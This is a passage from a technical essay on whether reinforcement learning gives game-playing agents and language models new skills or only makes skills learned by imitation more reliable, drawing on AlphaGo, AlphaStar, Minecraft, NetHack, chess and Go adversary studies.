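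They then kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned them, which removed 97.6%. Next, they dropped any concept that patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

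| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. No control group attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think that such experienced players would be less susceptible to this.

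In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. This allowed it to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, in return for a long-term advantage. Grandmasters already knew both techniques, but they were surprised that AlphaZero combined them in a position where people would follow ordinary principles and develop their pieces.

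Reinforcement learning and search are the only plausible sources of such a plan, because AlphaZero had no demonstrations to copy. It is less certain that the concepts are absent from human chess, because Schut and colleagues judged novelty using AlphaZero's network, which may represent its own games in more detail than human ones. Applying the same method to a network trained only on human games would show how many of these concepts imitation can also produce.

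### Old moves and changing fashions

Some of the supposedly new Go moves have human precedents. In 2014, two years before AlphaGo played Lee, a player asked in the Go forum thread *Low Chinese* why professionals had suddenly become so fond of the 3-3 invasion against the opening of that name. Lin also points out that beginners had always invaded lone star-point stones. AlphaGo's contribution was to omit the final exchanges and show that the invasion was good in many more positions.

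Players can also abandon good moves for poor reasons. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a reply that became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticized it in 1996, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Shin and colleagues noticed a slight rise and fall in the quality of the first ten moves during the 1980s, and suggest that players may have found better openings and then dropped them. A program that revives such a move corrects a human judgment rather than discovering a new move.

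Beheim doubts that the new programs transformed openings. In 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, the mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared. Programs that learned without human games also came to favor many openings that people already used. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly report that human moves over the past 300 years increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise after 2017.

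People had found good opening moves long before they had a program to learn from, so Ke Jie's verdict in 2017 looks too harsh. After losing to AlphaGo, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

Beheim's results are compatible with large changes later in the opening. The measures of yearly change cover only the first five moves, and the earliest of Ke Jie's invasions came on move six. Beheim also mapped games by their first 50 moves and found no new clusters after AlphaGo. But those clusters mostly reflect the first three moves, so a new corner sequence could spread without creating one. The rate of yearly change would also be low whether players had gone back to their old openings or settled on new ones.

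Fashion alone also does not explain why the quality of play improved. If professionals had merely been copying a famous program's style, their new moves could have lost as much advantage as their old ones, but they lost almost none. The corner sequences that became popular after 2017 also left the two players more evenly balanced, by the programs' estimates, than the ones they replaced.

The main weakness of this reply is that players learn from programs similar to the ones that judge their play. If the programs share a mistaken preference, players who copy it will appear to improve. The programs also evaluate positions as if a program will play the rest of the game, so a position they rate as good may be difficult for a person to handle. The army comparison has the same problem if a program also judged the quality of those games.

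AlphaGo Master began with human games, so its first network may already have given the early 3-3 invasion a small probability that reinforcement learning then increased. That would be sharpening, even though professionals saw the result as a revolution. A count of early 3-3 invasions in those games would show how many examples Master had to learn from, especially if it separated the old textbook sequence from the shorter one.

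## What else differs between an imitation agent and its reinforcement-learned successor

An agent fine-tuned with reinforcement learning usually differs from the imitation agent it started from in more than the training method. It has trained for longer, its developers may have worked harder on it, and the test opponents may suit one agent better than the other. Any of these differences can widen or narrow the measured gap between the two.

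### Extra experience and computing power

RL fine-tuning comes after cloning, so the finished agent has always had more training than the clone. The amount of extra training varies enormously. In the table, GPUs are graphics processors, TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and CPUs are ordinary processors, which mostly run the game.

| Agent | Imitation stage | Reinforcement learning stage |
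|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games; 50 GPUs for about 3 weeks | 1.28 million self-play games; 50 GPUs for 1 day |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 human games, then 16,000 expert wins; hardware and time not stated | 12 agents, each with 32 TPUs and 16,000 games running at once, for 44 days |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | 70,000 hours of video; 720 GPUs for about 9 days | 1.4 million ten-minute games; 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for about 6 days |
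| NetHack agent of Wołczyk and colleagues | 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play | 500 million steps to train a value function, then PPO on new games |

Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain in AlphaGo's policy network. Reinforcement learning took about 50 GPU-days, compared with about 1,050 for cloning. Silver and colleagues report 340 million cloning steps of 16 positions each, or 5.4 billion positions in total, so the clone had already gone through its training positions, in all their rotations and reflections, about 24 times. Reinforcement learning added fewer than 200 million positions, assuming roughly 150 moves per game.

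Reinforcement learning also took less GPU time than imitation for the Minecraft agent, about 480 GPU-days against 6,480. The larger figure is for OpenAI's main clone, which has twice as many parameters as the clone that reinforcement learning started from. More cloning would probably not have closed the gap, because Baker and colleagues found that the main clone's results in the game stopped improving a third of the way through its training. The rest of the training still made it a better starting point for fine-tuning.

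AlphaStar, by contrast, trained on far more play in reinforcement learning than in imitation. The league used about 16,900 TPU-days. At the speed Vinyals and colleagues report, each learning agent processed about 190 billion steps, or some 2,200 years of play at AlphaStar's average pace. Training used each step twice, so the agent may have trained on only about 1,100 years of distinct play. The human games contain about 37 years of play, counting both players.

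Whether to count this extra experience as part of reinforcement learning's effect depends on the purpose of the comparison. Most reinforcement learning works by having the agent play new games, so someone deciding how to build a strong agent should count the benefits of those games in the method's favor. Someone who wants to know whether agents learn more from rewards than from demonstrations has to hold the amount of training fixed. Grigsby and colleagues ran such a control in Pokémon, where extra training on old data improved the agent much less than the same amount of training on new games.

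### How strong a clone can get

The measured gain also depends on how good the clone is. Silver and colleagues trained Go clones with different numbers of filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer. Against the 192-filter clone that AlphaGo used in matches, a 128-filter clone won 36% of games and a 256-filter clone won 67%. These two differences add up to a gain of about 223 Elo points from doubling the width, almost as much as the 241 or more that reinforcement learning added. Comparing a reinforcement-learned version of the widest network with the narrowest clone might therefore have made the gain look nearly twice as large.

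How an agent samples its moves also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a clone can outplay its teachers by always taking the most probable move, which acts like a majority vote. They trained chess networks on games from the website Lichess played by humans rated below a certain cutoff. The networks received the games as text, one character at a time, without a board or the rules.

Neither network learned from rewards, but with a sampling temperature close to zero, the one trained on players rated below 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players below 1300 reached about 1500. The first was therefore about 450 points stronger than the best players it had imitated, which gives it an expected score of about 93% against them under the Elo formula.

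Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves at random. A clone that samples from its learned probabilities plays the best move 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable move plays the best move every time. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, the clone that always picks the most probable move makes that mistake every time.

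There was little to correct in most positions. According to estimates from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some.

The network trained on players rated below 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found that its training games contained less variety in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. AlphaGo's clone, which learned from strong amateurs, may therefore have had less to gain from a lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the method removes errors and is not evidence that a clone can find ideas that the players it learned from lacked.

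### Imitating a strong chess program

A much stronger teacher can produce a much stronger imitator. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on these 15.3 billion estimates. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead.

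They then entered it in a tournament against Stockfish and two programs trained by self-play, AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero:

| Player | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 |
| AlphaZero's policy network | No | 1777 |
| AlphaZero's value network | No | 1992 |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2292 |
| Leela's value network | No | 2418 |
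| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish, with the settings used for the estimates | Yes | 2711 |

Ruoss and colleagues' network matched Leela's policy network and beat both of AlphaZero's without any reinforcement learning of its own. This result does not show that imitation and reinforcement learning are equally good, because the networks differ in size, design and training data. AlphaZero's networks have only 27.6 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues also acknowledge that newer Leela networks of about the same size as theirs are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using its policy alone.

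The network also learned the value of every alternative move, whereas behavior cloning provides only the move the teacher chose. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on Stockfish's chosen moves solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, and one trained on Stockfish's move values solved 83.3%. Much of that difference seems to come from the number of training examples, because a typical position provides one best move but about 30 move values.

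The network trained on Stockfish's estimates still finished about 410 points below Stockfish. Producing those estimates one at a time would have taken Stockfish 8,864 days, so much of the search computation had moved from playing the game to preparing the training data. AlphaGo's developers could not have used this approach in the same way, because no existing Go program played as well as the human experts whose moves AlphaGo learned to imitate.

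### When offline RL should beat cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two methods mathematically when both learn from the same recordings. They assumed that the total reward stays between 0 and 1, as it does when a win counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected loss of reward compared with perfect play is at most

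cloning: (C − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

offline RL: √(C · S · H/N) + C · S · H/N.

N is the number of recorded decisions, S is the number of possible situations, and H is the effective length of the task. C measures how poorly the recordings cover perfect play. It equals 1 if they come from a perfect player, and is higher if they contain too few of the actions such a player would take.

More data reduces every term except (C − 1) · H/2, which comes from copying an imperfect teacher. Suppose H = 100 and S · H/N = 0.01. With a perfect teacher (C = 1), the upper bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. If C rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.51, while the bound for offline RL stays at 0.11.

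With a perfect teacher, no offline method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than cloning unless the task has helpful structure, such as having only a few critical decisions. A clone is trained to copy harmless choices as closely as decisive ones, whereas rewards can show which choices matter. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that offline RL trained on sufficiently noisy recordings can beat a clone of an expert, especially in long tasks.

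StarCraft II seems to fit these conditions, since its games are long, its players are imperfect and the reward comes only at the end. Offline RL beat the best clone there, but only modestly. In NetHack, offline RL did much worse than cloning, even though the teacher was far from perfect.

Neither result contradicts the theory, because its bounds are nearly uninformative for games this large. StarCraft II has vastly more possible situations than recorded decisions, so both bounds are far above 1, the largest possible loss. The analysis also assumes that a clone acts at random in any situation missing from its data, but a neural network can generalize from similar situations. In practice, offline RL's advantage depends heavily on the accuracy of its value estimates, and errors in those estimates ruined several of the StarCraft II agents.

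### Which opponents the agents face

Developers have tested fine-tuned agents against their own clones, against fixed panels of programs and against the public. These tests can rank two agents differently when strategies beat each other in cycles. Take a clone, an RL agent that practiced against copies of that clone, and an outsider with a different style, who win the following shares of their games:

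| | Against the clone | Against the RL agent | Against the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | – | 10% | 70% |
| RL agent | 90% | – | 20% |
| Outsider | 30% | 80% | – |

The head-to-head result puts the RL agent 382 Elo points above the clone. On a public ladder where everyone plays like the outsider, the clone would win 70% of its games and the RL agent 20%, so the RL agent would rank 388 points below the clone. On a mixed panel, the RL agent would score higher than the clone only if more than five-ninths of the opponents played like the clone.

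A rating based on all three pairings doesn't solve the problem. If each pair plays equally often, the RL agent and the outsider both win 55% of their games, so they get the same Elo rating, even though the outsider wins 80% of the games between them.

Real cycles are probably less damaging for agents trained against varied opponents. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles in AlphaStar's league in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found roughly three million, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, the kind that DeepMind tested on the ladder.

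A change of opponents can also shift an agent's rating without any cycle. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues earned a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against programs. They suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that programs play on in lost games where people would resign, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

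### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

In Go, there is a real cycle involving KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo usually recognizes the danger too late. Human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo, can easily beat the adversary.

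The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo when it played without search. Search helped KataGo only a little, since the adversary still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it beat the updated networks too, with the ring at the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

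KataGo's developer added positions from more adversaries to its training in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another version of the attack, with a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against a KataGo network from that May, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The added training made the attack harder to carry out but did not remove the weakness.

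These results do not show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness. Such rings may be rare in the self-play games KataGo learned from, but they are probably rare in human games too, so a clone could have the same weakness. To test whether reinforcement learning makes an agent easier to exploit, researchers could train one adversary against the clone and another against the fine-tuned agent, with the same budget for each. Ordinary ratings, such as those from AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, do not measure how easily an agent can be exploited.

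### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would start with two copies of the same clone, then train one with reinforcement learning and the other with the same amount of further imitation on the best recordings. The developers would choose the best sampling temperature for each copy using one group of opponents, then measure both against a second group that neither had met in training. Both copies would use the same amount of search during play, or none. The developers would repeat the comparison several times with different random seeds, because two training runs with identical settings can produce agents of different strength.

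None of the main comparisons meets all of these conditions:

| Comparison | Same network | Equal further training for the clone | Tuned clone | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's two policy networks | Yes | No, but the RL stage was short | No | Partly, against Pachi at different settings |
| AlphaStar on the ladder | Yes | No | Partly, with expert wins | Yes, against the public |
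| Offline actor-critic in StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | Yes | No | Partly, with early-game videos | Yes, in new worlds |
| Kickstarted NetHack agent | Yes | No | No, since a later clone scored 49% higher | Yes, in new dungeons |

None of these agents searched during play. The offline StarCraft II comparison meets the most conditions, and its gain over the tuned clone was only 63 to 78 Elo points, perhaps largely because the agent played no new games. A fair test of ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore find a larger gain. The test was also not fully independent, because six of the seven opponents Mathieu and colleagues used were the team's own reference agents, trained on the same human games. They partly addressed this by reporting a robustness score based on each agent's lowest win rate against any of the seven.

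Repeated training runs matter most when the gap is small. Suppose an agent's strength varies between runs with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 71 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap like the one in the offline comparison. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 32 points.

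Baker and colleagues justified using single training runs by arguing that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs. That argument is adequate for a gap as large as theirs, but not for the 63 Elo points in the offline comparison, which also rests on single runs. In NetHack, Piterbarg and colleagues averaged their scores over six runs, so their smaller differences are easier to trust.

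## How to tell a new skill from a more reliable old one

A policy network rarely rules out an action completely. Its final step is usually a softmax, which turns a score x for each available action into a probability:

π(a|s) = exp(x_a) / Σ exp(x_b),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. An exponential is always greater than zero, so even a terrible move keeps a tiny probability. Silver and colleagues applied a softmax to all legal moves in AlphaGo's policy networks, so the clone could in principle have played every game its RL successor ever won.

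Given enough attempts, the clone could therefore produce any legal behavior. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines an expanded capability as solving a problem that the original model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Almost no problem meets that condition if it is taken literally. The paper's experiments stopped at 64 attempts.

### How many attempts a success takes

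If a clone has coverage p, meaning that each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A clone that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a clone fails n times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3/n.

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and calculate

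pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. With one success in 200 attempts and k = 100, half of the groups include the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.5% into the simpler formula gives 39%. The simpler formula is too low on average because overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

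Sampling settings also affect whether a skill looks new. For one of their programming models, Chen and colleagues got the best results from a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100 attempts, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A clone tested with the settings that work best for a single game may therefore look less capable than it is. Some sampling rules also discard the least probable actions, which makes rare behavior impossible to observe.

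In games with random worlds, k attempts at one world are different from one attempt at each of k worlds. For example, a Minecraft agent trained by imitation might find diamonds only when a chest near its starting point contains some. It would eventually succeed if it played thousands of worlds, but thousands of attempts at a typical world would all fail.

Long tasks make a low success rate especially hard to interpret. Suppose a game takes 1,000 decisions and a single wrong one loses it. A clone that decides correctly 99% of the time wins with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 times in 100,000. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 99.9%, it wins 37% of the time. The agent now wins about 8,500 times as often, although it takes no new actions.

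In a test of 1,000 games, this clone would have a 96% chance of never succeeding. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would take about 69,000 games, or 16 months of continuous play at ten minutes a game. Each learning agent in AlphaStar's league had 16,000 games running at once. At that scale, the 69,000 games would take about 45 minutes at normal speed, so whether the skill counted as new would depend on the tester's hardware.

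In most games, a player can make some mistakes and still succeed, but the pattern is similar. If the player can survive three wrong decisions, the clone succeeds in about 1% of games and the improved agent in 98%.

An agent may also have several ways to succeed, some of which the clone covers much better than others. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, account for this by comparing a model π̂ with a target policy π:

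Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is the task and y is a complete attempt by the target policy. Despite its name, this quantity measures what is missing, namely the share of the target's behavior that is at least N times rarer in the model. Suppose an RL agent uses three plans in 60%, 30% and 10% of its games, and the clone uses them in 20%, 1% and 0.001%. The ratios are 3, 30 and 10,000. At N = 100, only the third plan is missing, so Cov_N is 10%. If the model makes about N attempts and keeps the best one, its success rate falls short of the target's by at most roughly this share.

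A lower cloning loss does not guarantee better coverage. In the same paper's graph puzzle experiment, the model's match to its training data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. Baker and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in Minecraft, where their smallest clone was the worst at predicting players' actions in new web videos but did best in the game before any fine-tuning.

### Playing more games, or starting further on

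The most direct test is to let the clone play many games and count its successes. A natural choice is to let it play as many games as the reinforcement learning run used, because RL could reinforce anything the clone does even a few times in that many games. OpenAI came closest to this in Minecraft, where Baker and colleagues had their base clone play 2,500 hour-long games. It got no further than a crafting table on the way to a diamond pickaxe. But this was only about 1% as much play as their reinforcement learning run, and the clone could still have a success rate of up to 0.12% at the next step. The count also has to exclude lucky successes, such as getting iron from a treasure chest.

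Starting the clone from a later position tests whether it can do the later parts of a task, which it rarely reaches on its own. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes a systematic version of this test for language models, called the handoff curve. The tester supplies the first t steps of a correct solution and measures the probability H(t) that the model completes the rest. H(t) − H(0) measures how much those steps help. In Minecraft, a tester could save a skilled player's game after each new item and start the clone from each save. If the clone succeeded much more often once it had a furnace, making the furnace would be the main obstacle.

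Wołczyk and colleagues tested agents from later positions in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, they first trained an agent only on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game and repeatedly tested it in Room 7. With plain fine-tuning, its success in that room fell considerably. Its success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room by itself, but never returned to its original level. Someone who watched only complete games could have mistaken this relearning for a new skill.

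As in NetHack, such tests can overstate the clone's ability by giving it a better position than it would have reached by itself. They can also put an agent with memory at a disadvantage, because it lacks its usual record of what came before.

### Checking the clone's probabilities

Researchers can also compute the clone's probability for each action the RL agent took in its games. This requires no extra play, and very low probabilities show where the two policies differ.

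The probability of a whole game is much less useful. If the clone gave each of 1,000 actions a probability of 50%, the whole game would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹, but the clone's own games would be just as improbable. The RL agent's games therefore have to be compared with the clone's. Interchangeable actions are another problem. A StarCraft clone may give a low probability to sending one worker only because it would usually send the one next to it.

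The best-known estimate of how likely a human would be to choose a game-playing agent's move is the 1-in-10,000 figure for AlphaGo's move 37, which covers only that move. DeepMind and OpenAI already compared their StarCraft II and Minecraft agents with policies trained to imitate humans when they calculated KL penalties during training. Breaking those penalties down by situation would show where each agent had moved furthest from human play.

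Wołczyk and colleagues made the comparison in the other direction, measuring how probable the original agent's actions were under the fine-tuned one. The task was to push an object around a wall with a simulated robot arm. After 100,000 steps, the fine-tuned agent still gave some of the original actions a high probability, but its success rate had already fallen to zero. It later relearned the task, but the probabilities did not return to their old values. It had found a different solution, so a recovered success rate does not necessarily mean the old skill has come back.

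Zhai and colleagues applied the method to a language model that answers questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. They took 200 successful runs by the RL-trained model and measured how probable the text was under the original model. The typical probability of each word or word fragment was about 48% in the search queries and 32% in the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mainly changed how the model used what it found rather than what it searched for. But reasoning may also be harder to predict than a short query. The same figures for the original model's own successful runs would help separate these explanations.

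### Giving the clone some help

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a clone more consistent without changing which action it prefers. If a gain from reinforcement learning disappears when the clone uses its best temperature, the gain probably came from fewer random errors. If the gain remains, reinforcement learning also changed the agent's preferences, but the move it now prefers may not be new. The clone might already have played that move 40% of the time while playing a worse one more often.

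Mathieu and colleagues ran this control in StarCraft II, and offline RL still beat imitation, though by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues tested chess models trained by imitation at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, but had no RL versions to compare them with.

Choosing the best of several attempts can bring out more of what a clone can do, if something can recognize a good attempt. A player cannot replay a lost match and keep the best result, so game programs use search to compare possible moves before choosing one. Search raised AlphaGo's clone by about 900 Elo points without a value network. But search also calculates consequences that the clone's network may not have learned to predict. If a clone with search matches an RL agent without it, search can replace the RL training, but the clone did not necessarily have the skill already.

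### Testing components and changing the conditions

Another approach is to test each part of a task separately. Baker and colleagues came close to this in a side experiment on written instructions. They took the base clone they had used for reinforcement learning, trained it further on captioned videos, and put it in front of an open crafting window with various materials. The instructions had little effect, because the clone tended to make whatever players usually make next. Given the materials for a stone pickaxe, it often made one even when instructed to make a wooden one.

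So making a stone pickaxe was probably not a new skill for the RL agent, although OpenAI's early-game clone never made one in 1,000 complete games. Baker and colleagues gave no success rate, and the clone did not have to place and open a crafting table, because the window was already open. Smelting iron, the step where reinforcement learning from the base clone stalled, has not been tested this way.

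Testing components separately can also miss skills that an agent shows only in context. Even a clone that has every component may be unable to choose the right one at the right time.

Changing the game's conditions tests whether an agent has learned a general skill or one particular solution. Salimans and Chen's agent for Montezuma's Revenge, for example, lost most of its score when the game randomly repeated some of its actions. This drop does not show whether the behavior was new, because an old skill can be just as fragile. Testing the clone under the same changes would help. If the clone still succeeded occasionally and the RL agent no longer succeeded, reinforcement learning would have made one route reliable but weakened a more general ability.

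### Why winning is a poor measure of coverage

Pass@k is misleading when success means beating an opponent. A player with a 1% chance of winning each game has a 95% chance of winning at least one of 300. At k = 300, this player would look almost as capable as a champion. The few wins may also come from the opponent's blunders rather than the player's skill. And if the opponent learns between games, the attempts are no longer independent.

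Counting individual decisions works better. For a single Go move, the network outputs the probability directly, so researchers can calculate pass@k, the chance that the move appears at least once in k samples, without playing any games. A move with a probability of 0.5% has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

Researchers could apply this to AlphaGo by collecting positions in which the RL network and the clone ranked different moves first. A much stronger program, such as KataGo, could identify the positions where the RL network's move was better, and researchers could then look up the probability the clone had assigned to that move. If nearly all these probabilities were above one in a thousand, the gain would be mostly sharpening. Moves with probabilities below one in a million would be good candidates for new skills. For plans of several moves, the stronger program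 should also choose the opponent's replies, so that the clone gets no credit for an opponent's mistakes.

### Complete solutions and component skills

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two properties of the original model. One is its coverage of complete solutions, measured by pass@k at the largest feasible k. The other is its mastery of the component skills, measured by its success rate on the weakest one when it has to do each separately. Together they give three cases:

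- Amplification: the model has the components and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes these more frequent, so performance rises mostly at small k.
- Composition-limited: the model has the components but almost never combines them successfully. Reinforcement learning can improve performance even at large k, but only if training produces some successes to reward.
- Acquisition-limited: the model lacks at least one component and probably needs more examples before reinforcement learning can help.

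A model could also appear to solve complete tasks while failing the component tests. Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are faulty or that the model is using another method.

To test the framework, Qu trained three small language models on two operations. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. For example, applying F and then G to 27415 gives 74152 and then 04152. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G.

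Each model learned different sets of examples by imitation and then received the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only when every step was correct. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Examples learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
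| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The fourth row is the most informative. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for them separately, but none solved any of the 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then failed completely in the two Qwen models, which could perform each component but never received a reward for combining them correctly.

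Gemma improved because it could already solve a few problems before reinforcement learning. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before that training began. At that rate, it had a 64% chance of solving none of the 150 test problems, so the test had missed a small amount of coverage that reinforcement learning could use.

Reinforcement learning improved all nine versions that could already solve at least one test problem, but only one of the nine that had solved none. Mastery of the components predicted improvement less reliably. Models that had learned F and 300 combinations almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing components improves on predictions made from coverage alone. The models and the task were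 also very small, and real games rarely divide so neatly into components.

### Where the game agents belong

Applied to the game agents, the two axes give the following provisional picture:

| Agent and goal | Clone's coverage of complete solutions | Clone's component skills | Likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's RL network: winning without search | Under 20% of games won against the RL network (measured) | Mostly present (inferred from a similar clone's move rankings) | Amplification (inferred) |
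| AlphaStar: playing at Grandmaster level | One win in 740 to one in 60,000 against the final agent (inferred from ratings) | Could build every unit (measured), skill in using them unknown | Composition-limited (inferred) |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent: making a diamond pickaxe | No furnace or pickaxe in 1,000 hour-long games (measured) | Could craft a stone pickaxe (observed, no rate given), smelting unknown | Composition-limited, perhaps acquisition-limited at smelting (inferred) |
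| Kickstarted NetHack agent: getting deeper into the dungeon | Rarely left the first level (measured) | Some skill on level 4 and in Sokoban (measured) | Composition-limited (partly measured) |

AlphaGo is the clearest case of amplification, although coverage was measured for winning games, not for particular moves. Vinyals and colleagues explain their use of human data in AlphaStar by describing a composition problem. An agent that fights with ground units is very unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of actions needed to build flying units and use them well.

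Whether the Minecraft agent learned a new skill or became more reliable at an old one depends on which reward counts as success. OpenAI rewarded every item on the way to the diamond pickaxe, so the agent only needed to succeed occasionally at the next step for training to reinforce it. The run that stalled at smelting resembles Qu's Qwen models, which never produced a correct combination that could be rewarded.

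In the NetHack experiments, plain fine-tuning and kickstarting began with the same clone, with the same coverage and component skills, but plain fine-tuning ruined the clone while kickstarting doubled its score. Those two axes describe only what the clone can do before reinforcement learning, so predicting the outcome also requires considering whether the training method will preserve the clone's skills until the agent needs them.

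## What the game results say about reinforcement learning in language models

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives language models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Game agents are relevant because language models also start with imitation, much as those agents did. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people. The loss is the same as in behavior cloning, so the base model is in effect a clone of those writers. Developers often train it further on worked solutions, a second round of cloning called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before applying RL.

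For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and answer i gets the training weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r_i is the answer's reward and both statistics cover the group of answers to that question. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in about 8% of its groups of eight. At 0.1%, the figure is 0.8%. Coverage therefore matters for the same reason as in games.

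*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that RL only draws out what a base model can already do. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that models learn new skills during RL by combining old ones. Qu argues that the question has no answer until someone specifies what the base model could do before RL.

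### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions of them, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions were ahead on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one run, a model with 7 billion parameters practiced on 2,000 mathematics problems, and the team tested it on 821 others:

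| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
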